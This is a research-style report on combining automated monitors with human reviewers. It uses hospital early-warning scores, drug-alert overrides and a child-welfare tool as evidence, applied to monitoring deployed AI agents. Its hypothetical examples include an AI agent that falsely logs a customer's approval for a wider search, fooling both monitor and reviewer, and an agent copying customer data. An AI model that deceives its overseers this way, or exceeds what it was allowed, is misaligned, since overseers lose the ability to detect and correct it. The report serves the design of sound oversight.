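Tuning a monitor before deciding who will review its alerts can produce the wrong threshold. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person and an automatic monitor as a single detection system, with cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories in mind. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the monitor its own best balance of detections and false alarms. They found that this threshold is not the best one for the person and monitor together, because the pair's performance depended heavily on how the person's way of monitoring interacted with the threshold. Sorkin and Woods concluded that designers could make large gains by taking the operator's workload into account when choosing it.

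In the 100,000-session example, if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the strict threshold is better for the monitor alone, but the loose one is better once a reviewer is added. With the reviewer, the strict threshold catches 9.6 failures with 5 false alarms, for a net benefit of about 9.5. The loose threshold has a net benefit of about 13.9, because the reviewer removes most of the false alarms that had made it the worse choice.

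This comparison counts only the harm of acting wrongly and leaves out the work of reading about 900 more alerts a day. The loose threshold remains better as long as the burden of reading an alert is less than roughly half the harm of acting on a false one. The reviewer must also be able to read over 1,000 alerts a day without becoming less accurate, which is the kind of workload limit that Sorkin and Woods had in mind.

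### When monitor and reviewer make the same mistakes

Sorkin and Woods treated the person and the monitor as "partially correlated", and in AI monitoring the correlation could be strong. If an AI agent falsely writes in its log that the customer approved a wider search, the entry may mislead both the monitor and the reviewer. The reviewer's judgement is not an independent check because it relies on the same text.

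Suppose two of the 20 failures come with a false explanation that fools anyone who reads the log. The monitor catches the other 18. A person who read all the logs would catch 16 of those 18, for a sensitivity of 80% across all 20 failures.

| Rule | Failures caught if errors were independent | Failures caught with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 14.4 | 16 |
| Either suffices | 19.6 | 18 |

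If either party can raise the alarm, the independence formula predicts that 2% of failures will go undetected, but the true figure is 10% because the person catches no failures that the monitor missed. When both must agree, the overlap looks like an advantage because the person tends to recognise the failures that the monitor flagged, but the two deceptive failures go undetected under every rule.

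A single correction covers both cases. Let c be the covariance between the two parties' successes on real failures, which is positive when they tend to catch the same ones. Then:

share of failures that both catch = s_M × s_R + c

share of failures that both miss = (1 − s_M) × (1 − s_R) + c

In the example, c is 0.08. Sound sessions have their own covariance, because an authorised security test, for instance, can look like an attack to both the monitor and the reviewer. A reviewer who wrongly flags 5% of ordinary sound sessions might therefore wrongly confirm 30% of the sound sessions that triggered alerts. The company would then act on 300 false alarms instead of 50.

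How a company tests its reviewers therefore matters. If it measures their sensitivity and specificity on actual alerts, multiplying the rates gives the right answer for the "both must agree" rule even when errors are correlated, because the measurements already include the correlation. If it tests them on a random mix of sessions, the product can be badly wrong. For the "either suffices" rule, the company needs to know how often reviewers find failures the monitor missed, which a test on alerts cannot show.

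Some theoretical work on checking AI output assumes that human and automated checks are independent. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models human skill and an automated checker as sources whose precision adds up, so in its model a second check always helps. In practice, a company can bring its reviewers closer to independence by giving them evidence that the agent did not write, such as server records or the customer's own account.

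### Nurses' intuition beside NEWS

Hospital studies are a rare source of real cases on which to compare the rules, though they apply to AI monitoring only by analogy. In *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024), nurses at a hospital near Brussels rated nine signs, such as restlessness, a change in behaviour or a staring gaze. The study compared these ratings with NEWS, using a threshold of 5 for each.

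Of 313 patients, 10 died, had an emergency resuscitation call or were unexpectedly moved to intensive care within 24 hours. The nurses' scale had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 93%, compared with 30% and 97% for NEWS. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate how the combined rules would have performed.

| Rule | Patients flagged | Events caught (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
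| NEWS alone | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| Nurses' scale alone | 31 | 9 | 22 |
| Both must agree | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Either suffices | 38 | 10 | 28 |

The numbers of patients flagged follow directly from the published counts, but the numbers of events caught under the two combined rules are inferred. Haegdorens and colleagues report that flagging patients on either score gives the greatest net benefit in hospitals willing to assess more than seven patients to find one event. NEWS flagged seven patients whom the nurses' scale did not, so this break-even point implies that exactly one of them had an event, which must be the one event the scale missed.

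The results follow the pattern the formulas predict. Requiring NEWS and the nurses' scale to agree would have almost eliminated false alarms but missed eight of the ten events. Acting on either would have caught every event, with six more false alarms than the nurses' scale alone. A hospital that let nurses dismiss NEWS alerts but not escalate without one would have left most of the nurses' knowledge unused.

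With only ten events, the sensitivity estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to almost 100% for the nurses' scale and about 7% to 65% for NEWS. The scale caught seven events that NEWS missed, and NEWS caught one that the scale missed. If the two methods were equally sensitive, a split at least this uneven among those eight events would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

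The design may also have favoured the nurses. They could fill in the scale when a patient worried them, not only at admission, which would make the scale look better at identifying sick patients. They took the NEWS readings themselves, on a device that displayed the score, so the score may already have influenced their intuition. And a worried nurse can cause the events the study counted as failures, by calling for help or prompting a move to intensive care. The study is good evidence that nurses notice things NEWS leaves out, but weak evidence that their judgement is three times as sensitive.

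### The Worry Factor

A larger study at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), measured nurses' worry directly. Nurses on four wards scored each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift, and again if their view changed. A score of 2 or more meant the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift).

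Nurses identified 492 possible deteriorations. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined each case, and a majority confirmed 380 of them, or 77%. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right in 68% of cases, compared with 79% for the others.

Transfer to intensive care, a stricter test, had a base rate of 0.15% per patient-day. A worry score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8, which raised the risk to 2.6%. A score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4, which raised it to 5.8%. Even at that score, the highest possible, about 94 patients in 100 did not go to intensive care within a day. The nurses weren't necessarily wrong to worry, because many patients deteriorate and recover on the ward.

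Multiplying these ratios by those of an early-warning score would wrongly count some evidence twice, because a racing pulse, for example, both raises the score and worries the nurse. At the Birmingham hospital that Pankhurst and colleagues studied, a NEWS2 score of 5 or more had a likelihood ratio of about 9 for death or an unplanned admission to intensive care. Multiplying 9 by 17.8 would suggest a risk of about 19% for a Mayo patient with a high NEWS2 score and a very worried nurse, but that figure includes the double counting. The right calculation needs the likelihood ratio of worry among patients with the same NEWS2 score, which Romero-Brufau and colleagues did not measure. They observe that worry had a larger area under the ROC curve than most published early-warning scores, but the figures for those scores come from other patients.

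The Mayo results also show that a nurse's escalation can become an alert for another clinician to judge. When nurses raised a score to 4 during a shift, they called a doctor or other senior clinician 98% of the time, but that clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of cases. Nurses could escalate without an alert, but the clinician they called still decided what happened next, so in practice two people had to agree.

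### "Staff member is worried" as a reason to call

Many hospitals formally allow nurses to call a rapid-response team because they are worried about a patient. These teams are made up of clinicians with critical-care skills who come to a ward when a patient meets certain criteria. *Circadian pattern of activation of the medical emergency team* lists one teaching hospital's criteria, which include a pulse below 40 or above 130, a systolic blood pressure below 90 and a category called "staff member is worried".

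Hospitals use nurses' worry as a criterion in different ways, according to the systematic review *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015). Some let a nurse call the team for either worry or abnormal vital signs alone. Others add worry to a combined score, so the vital signs must also be getting worse. According to the review, this reduces a nurse's chance to call early.

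Douw and colleagues found 37 signs behind nurses' worry in 18 studies. A typical early-warning score includes some of these signs, such as a fall in blood oxygen, but not others, such as a patient who "does not look right". Nurses could become worried before any vital sign changed, but many studies reported worry about small changes in vital signs. Worry and the score therefore partly overlap, so the formulas for independent errors would exaggerate the benefit of using both. The review found it unclear whether adding worry as a criterion improves patients' outcomes.

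In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) examined 4,634 calls to the rapid-response team at a private hospital in São Paulo.

| Reason for the call | Calls | Patients who then went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal vital signs only | 1,574 | 50% |
| Worry and abnormal vital signs | 1,797 | 37% |
| Worry only | 1,263 | 40% |

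A rule based only on vital signs would not have triggered the 1,263 calls made from worry alone, at least not at that moment. About 500 of those patients went to intensive care, so nurses were not using the criterion frivolously.

The study does not show how many deteriorations the nurses missed, because it includes only patients for whom someone called the team. Gentil and colleagues suggest that worry may have prevented moves to intensive care, but the study does not show this either, since patients in the worry-only group may simply have been less ill. Patients with both worry and abnormal vital signs were moved to intensive care least often, although they should have been moved most often if the two were separate evidence of the same danger. Worried nurses may have called earlier, or nurses may have recorded worry more often in some kinds of case than in others. Either way, the rate of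 moves to intensive care is a poor measure of whether a call was justified.

### People combined with AI

Experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice are closer to AI monitoring, but few resemble a search for rare failures in a deployed model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

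| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice usually helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This implies that people weighted their own judgement and the AI's output poorly, since with proper weights they would have done at least as well as the better of the two. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer with full discretion does.

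One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Across the studies in the analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

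The loss has persisted with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure has a confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18 and is based on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

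AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers for this update, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. An AI agent from a different model family audited a sample and largely agreed, but the researchers acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors. The same could happen if an AI company used a second model to review its monitor's alerts.

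The comparison with the better of the two needs care in AI monitoring because no company can have people read 100,000 sessions a day. The choice is between acting automatically on every alert and having someone review the alerts. Both meta-analyses also mix many measures of performance, so they do not show whether the losses came from missed cases or false alarms.

A reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the monitor. The reviewer in the 100,000-session example has lower sensitivity and specificity than the monitor at its loose threshold, but still raises the net benefit from about 8 to 13.9 when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That gain depends on the reviewer making different mistakes from the monitor and on false alerts vastly outnumbering real ones.

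The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The finding is consistent with the arithmetic of shared errors. A reviewer who rereads the log may only repeat the monitor's mistakes, but phoning the customer or checking the server records adds evidence that the monitor didn't have.

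## How often do reviewers override alerts, and how often are they right?

Most counts of overrides come from prescribing software, which warns doctors when, for example, a dose looks too high or the patient is allergic to the drug. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) cites published override rates of 49% to 96% for such alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%.

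Other counts fall within that range. Doctors at a Saudi hospital dismissed 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three English cardiology wards dismiss 69% of 199 alerts (2018, *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

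Prescribers usually dismiss drug alerts. The rates at which they do so apply to AI monitoring only by analogy, and they vary too widely to serve as a benchmark for an AI company's reviewers.

### Why an override rate is not a false alarm rate

Hauskrecht and colleagues built a monitor that flags unusual treatment decisions after heart surgery. A panel of doctors found 25% of its weakest alerts and 66% of its strongest useful. To compare this with other systems, the researchers assumed that published override rates closely approximate false alert rates, although they acknowledged that doctors may also dismiss useful alerts.

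That assumption can be wrong, because a doctor may dismiss a correct warning or change a prescription that was fine. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, looked for both mistakes in a Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the records behind 382 alerts and judged whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor had responded well.

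| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor dismissed it | Panel could not judge the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Irrelevant alert | 8 | 340 | 6 | 354 |
| Total | 21 | 355 | 6 | 382 |

The doctors dismissed more than half of the relevant alerts, even though their overall dismissal rate (92.9%) nearly matched the share of alerts that were irrelevant (92.7%). Their specificity was about 98%, but their sensitivity was only 46%.

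About 96% of the doctors' dismissals were right, but this is weak evidence of good judgment, because a doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 93% of the time.

Park and colleagues picked 20 kinds of alert that doctors often dismissed, so the rates do not describe the whole hospital. Only 28 alerts were relevant, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 65%. The panel members agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about which responses were appropriate. The software did not require doctors to answer alerts, so some "dismissals" may have been alerts that nobody read.

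The study also shows that a log can overcount accepted alerts. The hospital's log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but the published totals imply that doctors had overridden at least 155 of those 182. Many had cancelled the order and then prescribed the same drug again within 48 hours. Similarly, if a reviewer suspended an AI agent after an alert and restarted it unchanged that afternoon, a similar log would record the alert as accepted.

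Reviewers sometimes dismiss an alert but accept some of its advice. The most common reason doctors gave in the Saudi study was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by a promise to adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they followed through, their care was influenced by alerts that the software counted as overridden.

### What experts make of the dismissals

Poly and colleagues include two large studies by Nanji and colleagues that also assessed whether dismissing the alerts was appropriate. In the first, prescribers treating outpatients dismissed 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 52.6%. Experts examined 600 of the dismissals against agreed criteria and considered 53% appropriate. The second covered three years at a 793-bed hospital, where prescribers dismissed 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. About 60% of those dismissals were appropriate.

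Poly and colleagues give an overall figure of 46.2% for the inpatient study, the lowest in their range. This is lower than the rate they give for any of the study's three main alert types, so the overall figure may also include other types.

The averages combine types of alert with very different rates. The table adds a third study from the review, of six intensive care units at one Boston hospital. Each cell gives the share of alerts that prescribers dismissed and, in brackets, the share of dismissals assessed by experts that they considered appropriate.

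| Type of alert | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% (92%) | 82% (97%) | 84% (83%) |
| Drug interaction | 60% (12%) | 68% (62%) | 92% (82%) |
| Duplicate drug | 29% (82%) | 52% (98%) | – |
| Kidney function | 78% (12%) | – (2%) | 97% (88%) |

Prescribers were mostly right to dismiss allergy alerts, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. They also dismissed most kidney alerts in both outpatient and intensive care, but experts reached almost opposite verdicts in the two settings on whether those overrides were appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) also found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of outpatient alerts and that 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate.

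A high share of appropriate dismissals can be a sign of a poor monitor as much as of a good reviewer, because useless alerts are easy to dismiss correctly. In the intensive care study, half of the dismissed kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. The hospital's own tailored software had not raised them, but the commercial system that replaced it did. The study therefore does not show that intensive care doctors have much better judgement about kidneys.

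The measured share of appropriate overrides also depends on the sample and the experts' criteria. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts in primary care during the same three years as the outpatient study. Its researchers sampled 496 dismissals from the 62 prescribers who dismissed most often, and still judged 68.2% appropriate, compared with 12% in the outpatient study. The experts in most of Poly and colleagues' studies were applying criteria they had settled in advance, so their close agreement shows that they applied the criteria consistently but doesn't show that the criteria were right.

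There is less evidence about harm. Neither of Nanji and colleagues' studies measured it, and only five of the 23 studies in the review did. All five linked inappropriate dismissals to more injuries from drugs. In the study of six intensive care units, the rate of possible or definite injuries was 16.5 per 100 after inappropriate dismissals and 2.7 per 100 after appropriate ones. However, the reviewers were sure in only four of the 56 cases that the drug had caused the injury.

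Other intensive care studies found very little harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) reports that a review of more than 47,000 dismissed alerts identified seven injuries, which were again more common after mistaken dismissals. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no injuries after 43 dismissals of alerts about drugs that should not be combined. With so few cases, the true injury rate could be as high as about 7%. Wrong dismissals therefore seem to raise the risk of harm, but most lead to no detected harm.

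### High NEWS2 scores without an escalation

Nurses also do not follow the prescribed response to most high early-warning scores. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* covers 765 admissions to respiratory care in Nottingham. During evenings, nights and weekends, 8,971 sets of observations reached the key threshold of 5, but only 586 (6.5%) led to an urgent medical review. Staff escalated another 101 times when the score was below 5, making up 14.7% of all escalations.

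There were almost 12 high-scoring sets of observations per admission, and one review may cover a whole night of high scores. Some patients may also have had an agreed limit on their treatment. For these reasons, the 6.5% doesn't measure neglect, and it would be fairer to count episodes of deterioration instead of sets of observations.

Staff did pay attention to the NEWS2 score, since they were about 17 times as likely to escalate after a set of observations scoring 5 or above as after one scoring lower. They also responded to rising oxygen needs, which NEWS2 can miss. Among patients who already needed the most oxygen, staff escalated 16.0% of the time when the need was rising and 4.7% when it was stable.

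Of the 687 escalations, 57.6% led to a change in treatment. The share was 38% for scores of exactly 5 and higher for scores above and below that. The researchers suggest that nurses often call at a score of 5 because the protocol requires it, but call at lower scores because they are worried about the patient. If so, nurses identified patients who needed treatment more reliably by using their own judgement than by following the threshold alone.

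The death rates support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Of the patients whom staff escalated at least once, 24.4% died in hospital, compared with 7.3% of the others, so staff were generally choosing the sicker patients. But about 32 patients died without an out-of-hours escalation, and the study cannot show whether a review would have prevented any of these deaths.

### Justified dismissals and omissions

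When a high score isn't followed by a visit, someone may have judged the visit unnecessary, or nobody may have made a decision. Two interview studies show how both happen, but we can't tell from them how often each does.

In *Health professionals’ initial experiences and perceptions of the acceptability*, Carter, Saron and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 nurses and two doctors at a children's hospital in Liverpool about DETECT, an electronic early-warning system. A score of 6 or more triggered an alert, and staff could annotate it with their own judgement. This mattered for children with long-term conditions. One nurse said that many patients on her ward normally scored 4 because of their oxygen levels, so a 6 was less alarming for them than for other children.

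This kind of dismissal is justified when the nurse knows what is normal for the patient, because the score only measures distance from what is normal for most patients. In the interviews, one doctor described being able to ignore a high score in a familiar child but being left wondering about an unfamiliar one. An AI company might similarly have a customer whose weekly security tests always trigger alerts. A reviewer who knows the customer can dismiss these alerts quickly, but may also dismiss one caused by a real attack.

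The omissions had more ordinary causes. The hospital required nurses to enter observations in DETECT but did not require doctors to log in and respond, so some alerts reached nobody and nurses went back to paging doctors. Staff also missed alerts in noisy rooms, where the alarm sounded only once, and in stairwells without a signal. Carter and colleagues interviewed no doctor who had refused to use the system, so the accounts of those doctors' reasons come mostly from other staff.

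*Critical Points of Risk in Registered Nurses' Use* (Nadaf, Bench and colleagues, 2025) reports similar accounts from 16 nurses at a London hospital that used NEWS2. Healthcare assistants took most of the observations and sometimes saw ten patients before reporting any results, so a nurse might learn of a high score an hour late. Nurses also said that colleagues often made up the breathing rate instead of counting it, which made the score wrong before anyone could judge it.

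Senior nurses described deliberately dismissing alerts, telling the hospital's critical care outreach team to stand down when they knew why a patient's score was high and had already started treatment. One asked what the team could do that her own ward could not. She may have been right, but Nadaf and colleagues count this as a point of risk because a nurse who manages a deteriorating patient alone goes without the second opinion the alert would have brought.

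A record of only the scores and visits in Nottingham, London or Liverpool would look the same in all these cases. Without a recorded reason, no one could tell whether a nurse had decided against a visit or a doctor had never seen the alert.

### People who caught a faulty score

The best argument for giving reviewers discretion is that they can catch errors in the score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could test this because of a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation.

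Since August 2016, a tool has helped them by using public records to predict how likely each child is to be removed from home or reported again. It shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for removal reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers saw and the decisions they made. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

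They could do this because they also heard the call itself and could look up the family's records. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), this access let them see the correct welfare history that the tool was miscounting, and they sent cases for investigation despite low scores. In these cases, the workers escalated without an alert. They were looking for children at risk, not for software faults, but they still corrected a deployed model's errors, which makes this study closer to AI monitoring than most hospital evidence.

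Most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones, so the study provides less evidence about large errors. It also defines a "wrong" score as one that differs from the tool's proper calculation. The workers' decisions were closer to what a working tool would have recommended, but they may not have been right about the child.

### When people follow the machine instead

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence against it. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide its effects into errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine flagged nothing. The Seoul doctors who changed eight sound prescriptions made errors of commission.

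The London interviews contain examples of omission. A nurse described doctors reassuring her that "the NEWS is zero" when patients were visibly unwell. Junior nurses could see the patient, so they had the kind of independent evidence that helped the call workers, but some lacked the confidence or standing to act on it. One feared getting into trouble if she did not follow the protocol.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that the kind of task partly determines which of the two appears. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault in a cockpit, where the correct answer can in principle be known at the time. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do, where any method will sometimes be wrong. The level of automation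 also matters.

Other conditions shift the balance:

- complex tasks and time pressure make people rely on the machine more;
- having to answer to others for a decision reduces automation bias;
- watching a tool repeat the same mistake makes people rely on it less, while some control over its output makes them more willing to use it.

Whether reviewers override an error can also depend on its direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were too light but discount those that were too heavy.

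By this account, reviewers should be more prone to automation bias when checking whether an AI agent ran an unauthorised command, which is a diagnostic task, and more prone to aversion when predicting whether a user will misuse a model. This is an extrapolation, since these findings come from other kinds of work.

The same reviewer can both distrust alerts and trust their absence. When failures are rare, most alerts are false, but when there is no alert there is nearly always no failure, so the reviewer learns both habits from experience. They are reasonable on average but lead to missed failures. A heavy load of alerts may strengthen the distrust.

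### Dismissals that nobody follows up

Reviewers can only learn from a mistaken dismissal if someone discovers the mistake. Often nobody does, because the reviewer's decision determines whether anyone learns the true outcome. This is the selective labels problem, in which recorded outcomes come disproportionately from cases that people acted on.

One of the outcomes the child-welfare tool predicts is a child's removal from home after an investigation. If a worker closes the call without an investigation, no removal follows, so the decision looks correct whether or not the child was safe. If the decision was wrong, a later report about the child may reveal the mistake, but there may never be one.

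Drug alerts are unusual because dismissing one often tests whether the warning was right. In the six intensive care units, patients received the drug after two-thirds of the dismissed alerts, so researchers could look for injuries in the records. When an alert is accepted and the patient never gets the drug, researchers can't observe whether it would have caused harm. They can also miss some harm after dismissed alerts, because muscle damage from one common interaction takes longer to develop than a typical stay in intensive care.

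In AI monitoring, companies often can't find out whether a dismissed alert was correct. If a reviewer dismisses an alert about an agent that copied a customer's data, the harm may appear months later in another company's systems, with nothing to link it to the session. The company's records would then contain many confirmed failures among the alerts it acted on and hardly any among those it dismissed.

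In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, the reviewer at the loose threshold dismissed about 954 alerts a day, of which three or four were real failures. The reviewer was right in 99.6% of those dismissals but still missed one in five of the flagged failures. A colleague who rechecked 100 of the day's dismissals at random would have about a two in three chance of finding no mistakes.

The missing outcomes can also make the monitor worse. If a developer labels dismissed alerts as false alarms when training the next version, the monitor will learn to give low scores to the failures that reviewers tend to dismiss by mistake.

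## Does a heavy load of alerts make reviewers miss real failures?

A heavy load of alerts probably makes reviewers miss more real failures, but much of the evidence cited for this shows only that people respond to fewer alerts. In most studies of alert fatigue, researchers don't know which alerts were real, so they can't tell whether people missed more real failures or only dismissed more false alarms.

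The term "alert fatigue" also lumps together at least four mechanisms:

- too little time, where reviewers have so many alerts that they cannot examine each one properly;
- learned distrust, where reviewers respond less because most past alerts were false;
- habituation, where reviewers stop noticing an alert they have seen many times;
- the low-prevalence effect, where people miss a target more often when it is rare.

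Hiring more reviewers would allow more time for each alert but would not change the proportion of alerts that are false. In the example of 100,000 sessions, the loose threshold produces 1,018 alerts a day, of which 18 are real. A single reviewer working eight hours would have 28 seconds for each alert. Ten reviewers would have almost five minutes for each, but they would still see about 55 false alerts for every real one.

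### How fatigue can reverse the choice of threshold

In the example so far, the reviewer recognises 80% of the real failures among the alerts, however many alerts there are. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that this share is 80% at about 110 alerts a day and 50% at about 1,000.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 112 | 1,018 |
| Real failures flagged | 12 | 18 |
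| Failures caught without fatigue | 9.6 | 14.4 |
| Failures caught with fatigue | 9.6 | 9.0 |

The lower threshold flags six more failures, and the tired reviewer catches three of them. But the reviewer also catches only half of the 12 failures that the strict threshold had already flagged, which is 3.6 fewer than before. Each extra alert therefore takes time to read and also reduces the attention that every other alert gets.

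The loose threshold would still catch more failures if the reviewer's sensitivity stayed above about 53%. A tired reviewer might also confirm fewer false alerts, but this would not make up for the additional missed failures. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the loose threshold would have a net benefit of 9.0 even with no false alarms, compared with about 9.5 for the strict one.

### Workload and repeated reminders

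Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the effects of overload from those of habituation using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers measured how often clinicians accepted the alerts but did not judge which ones deserved acceptance, so the results don't show how often clinicians missed real failures.

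Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit, which would take the typical clinician from about 19% to about 14%. The rate was also 10% lower for every five percentage points added to the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence against the idea that people have too little time per alert, because a part-time clinician with few patients a year may be just as rushed in each appointment. The researchers had no data on time pressure.

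Differences between clinicians may also have causes other than alert load. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit were more likely to accept reminders, the opposite of the effect expected from overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that the clinicians' patients differed in some way that wasn't measured. A similar difference could explain some of the 30% fall.

To look for habituation, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians were getting used to a reminder, acceptance should have started high and then fallen. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. But six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical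 trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

Responses to repeated alerts for the same patient are also hard to interpret. Clinicians dismissed 87.9% of repeats when they had dismissed the reminder the first time, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. Habituation could explain this difference, but so could consistent judgement, since a good reason for dismissing a reminder will often still hold months later.

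One study that Ancker and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring missed problems. Experts reviewed patients' charts and identified drug interaction warnings that clinicians had wrongly dismissed. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time.

Another study they cite is weaker evidence of alert fatigue than it looks. After a hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Reduced fatigue could explain the drop, but so could the removal of alerts that pharmacists always dismissed. If the hospital had removed 50 such alerts from every 100, pharmacists would have dismissed 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without treating any alert differently.

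### False alarms and distrust

Frequent false alarms can lower operators' trust, after which they respond more slowly and less often, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Researchers call this the cry wolf phenomenon.

Some people may respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are right, which psychologists call probability matching. In the 100,000-session example, a reviewer who did this would act on about 11% of alerts at the strict threshold and 2% at the loose one. If they picked those alerts at random, they would catch, on average, 1.3 failures at the strict threshold and 0.3 at the loose one.

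Probability matching is a poor strategy even when most alerts are false. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the average alert is worth acting on at both thresholds unless the reviewer finds evidence against it.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how strongly false alarms affect responses. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes a test in which a sound warned participants of hazards in road scenes. In one experiment, the warnings sometimes missed a hazard and sometimes sounded when there was none, and participants ignored them whether their reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies found that drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, but others found similar compliance across different false alarm rates.

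One of those earlier studies found a benefit from false alarms. Drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard, presumably because they were still watching the road. A reviewer who distrusts alerts would get this benefit only by also looking at AI sessions that didn't trigger one.

Distrust of alarms can lead hospital ward staff to turn them off. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have indicated deterioration, and in some cases deliberately disabled them. These findings mostly describe how staff responded to alarms, but a disabled alarm cannot alert them to any deterioration.

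### Why people miss rare targets

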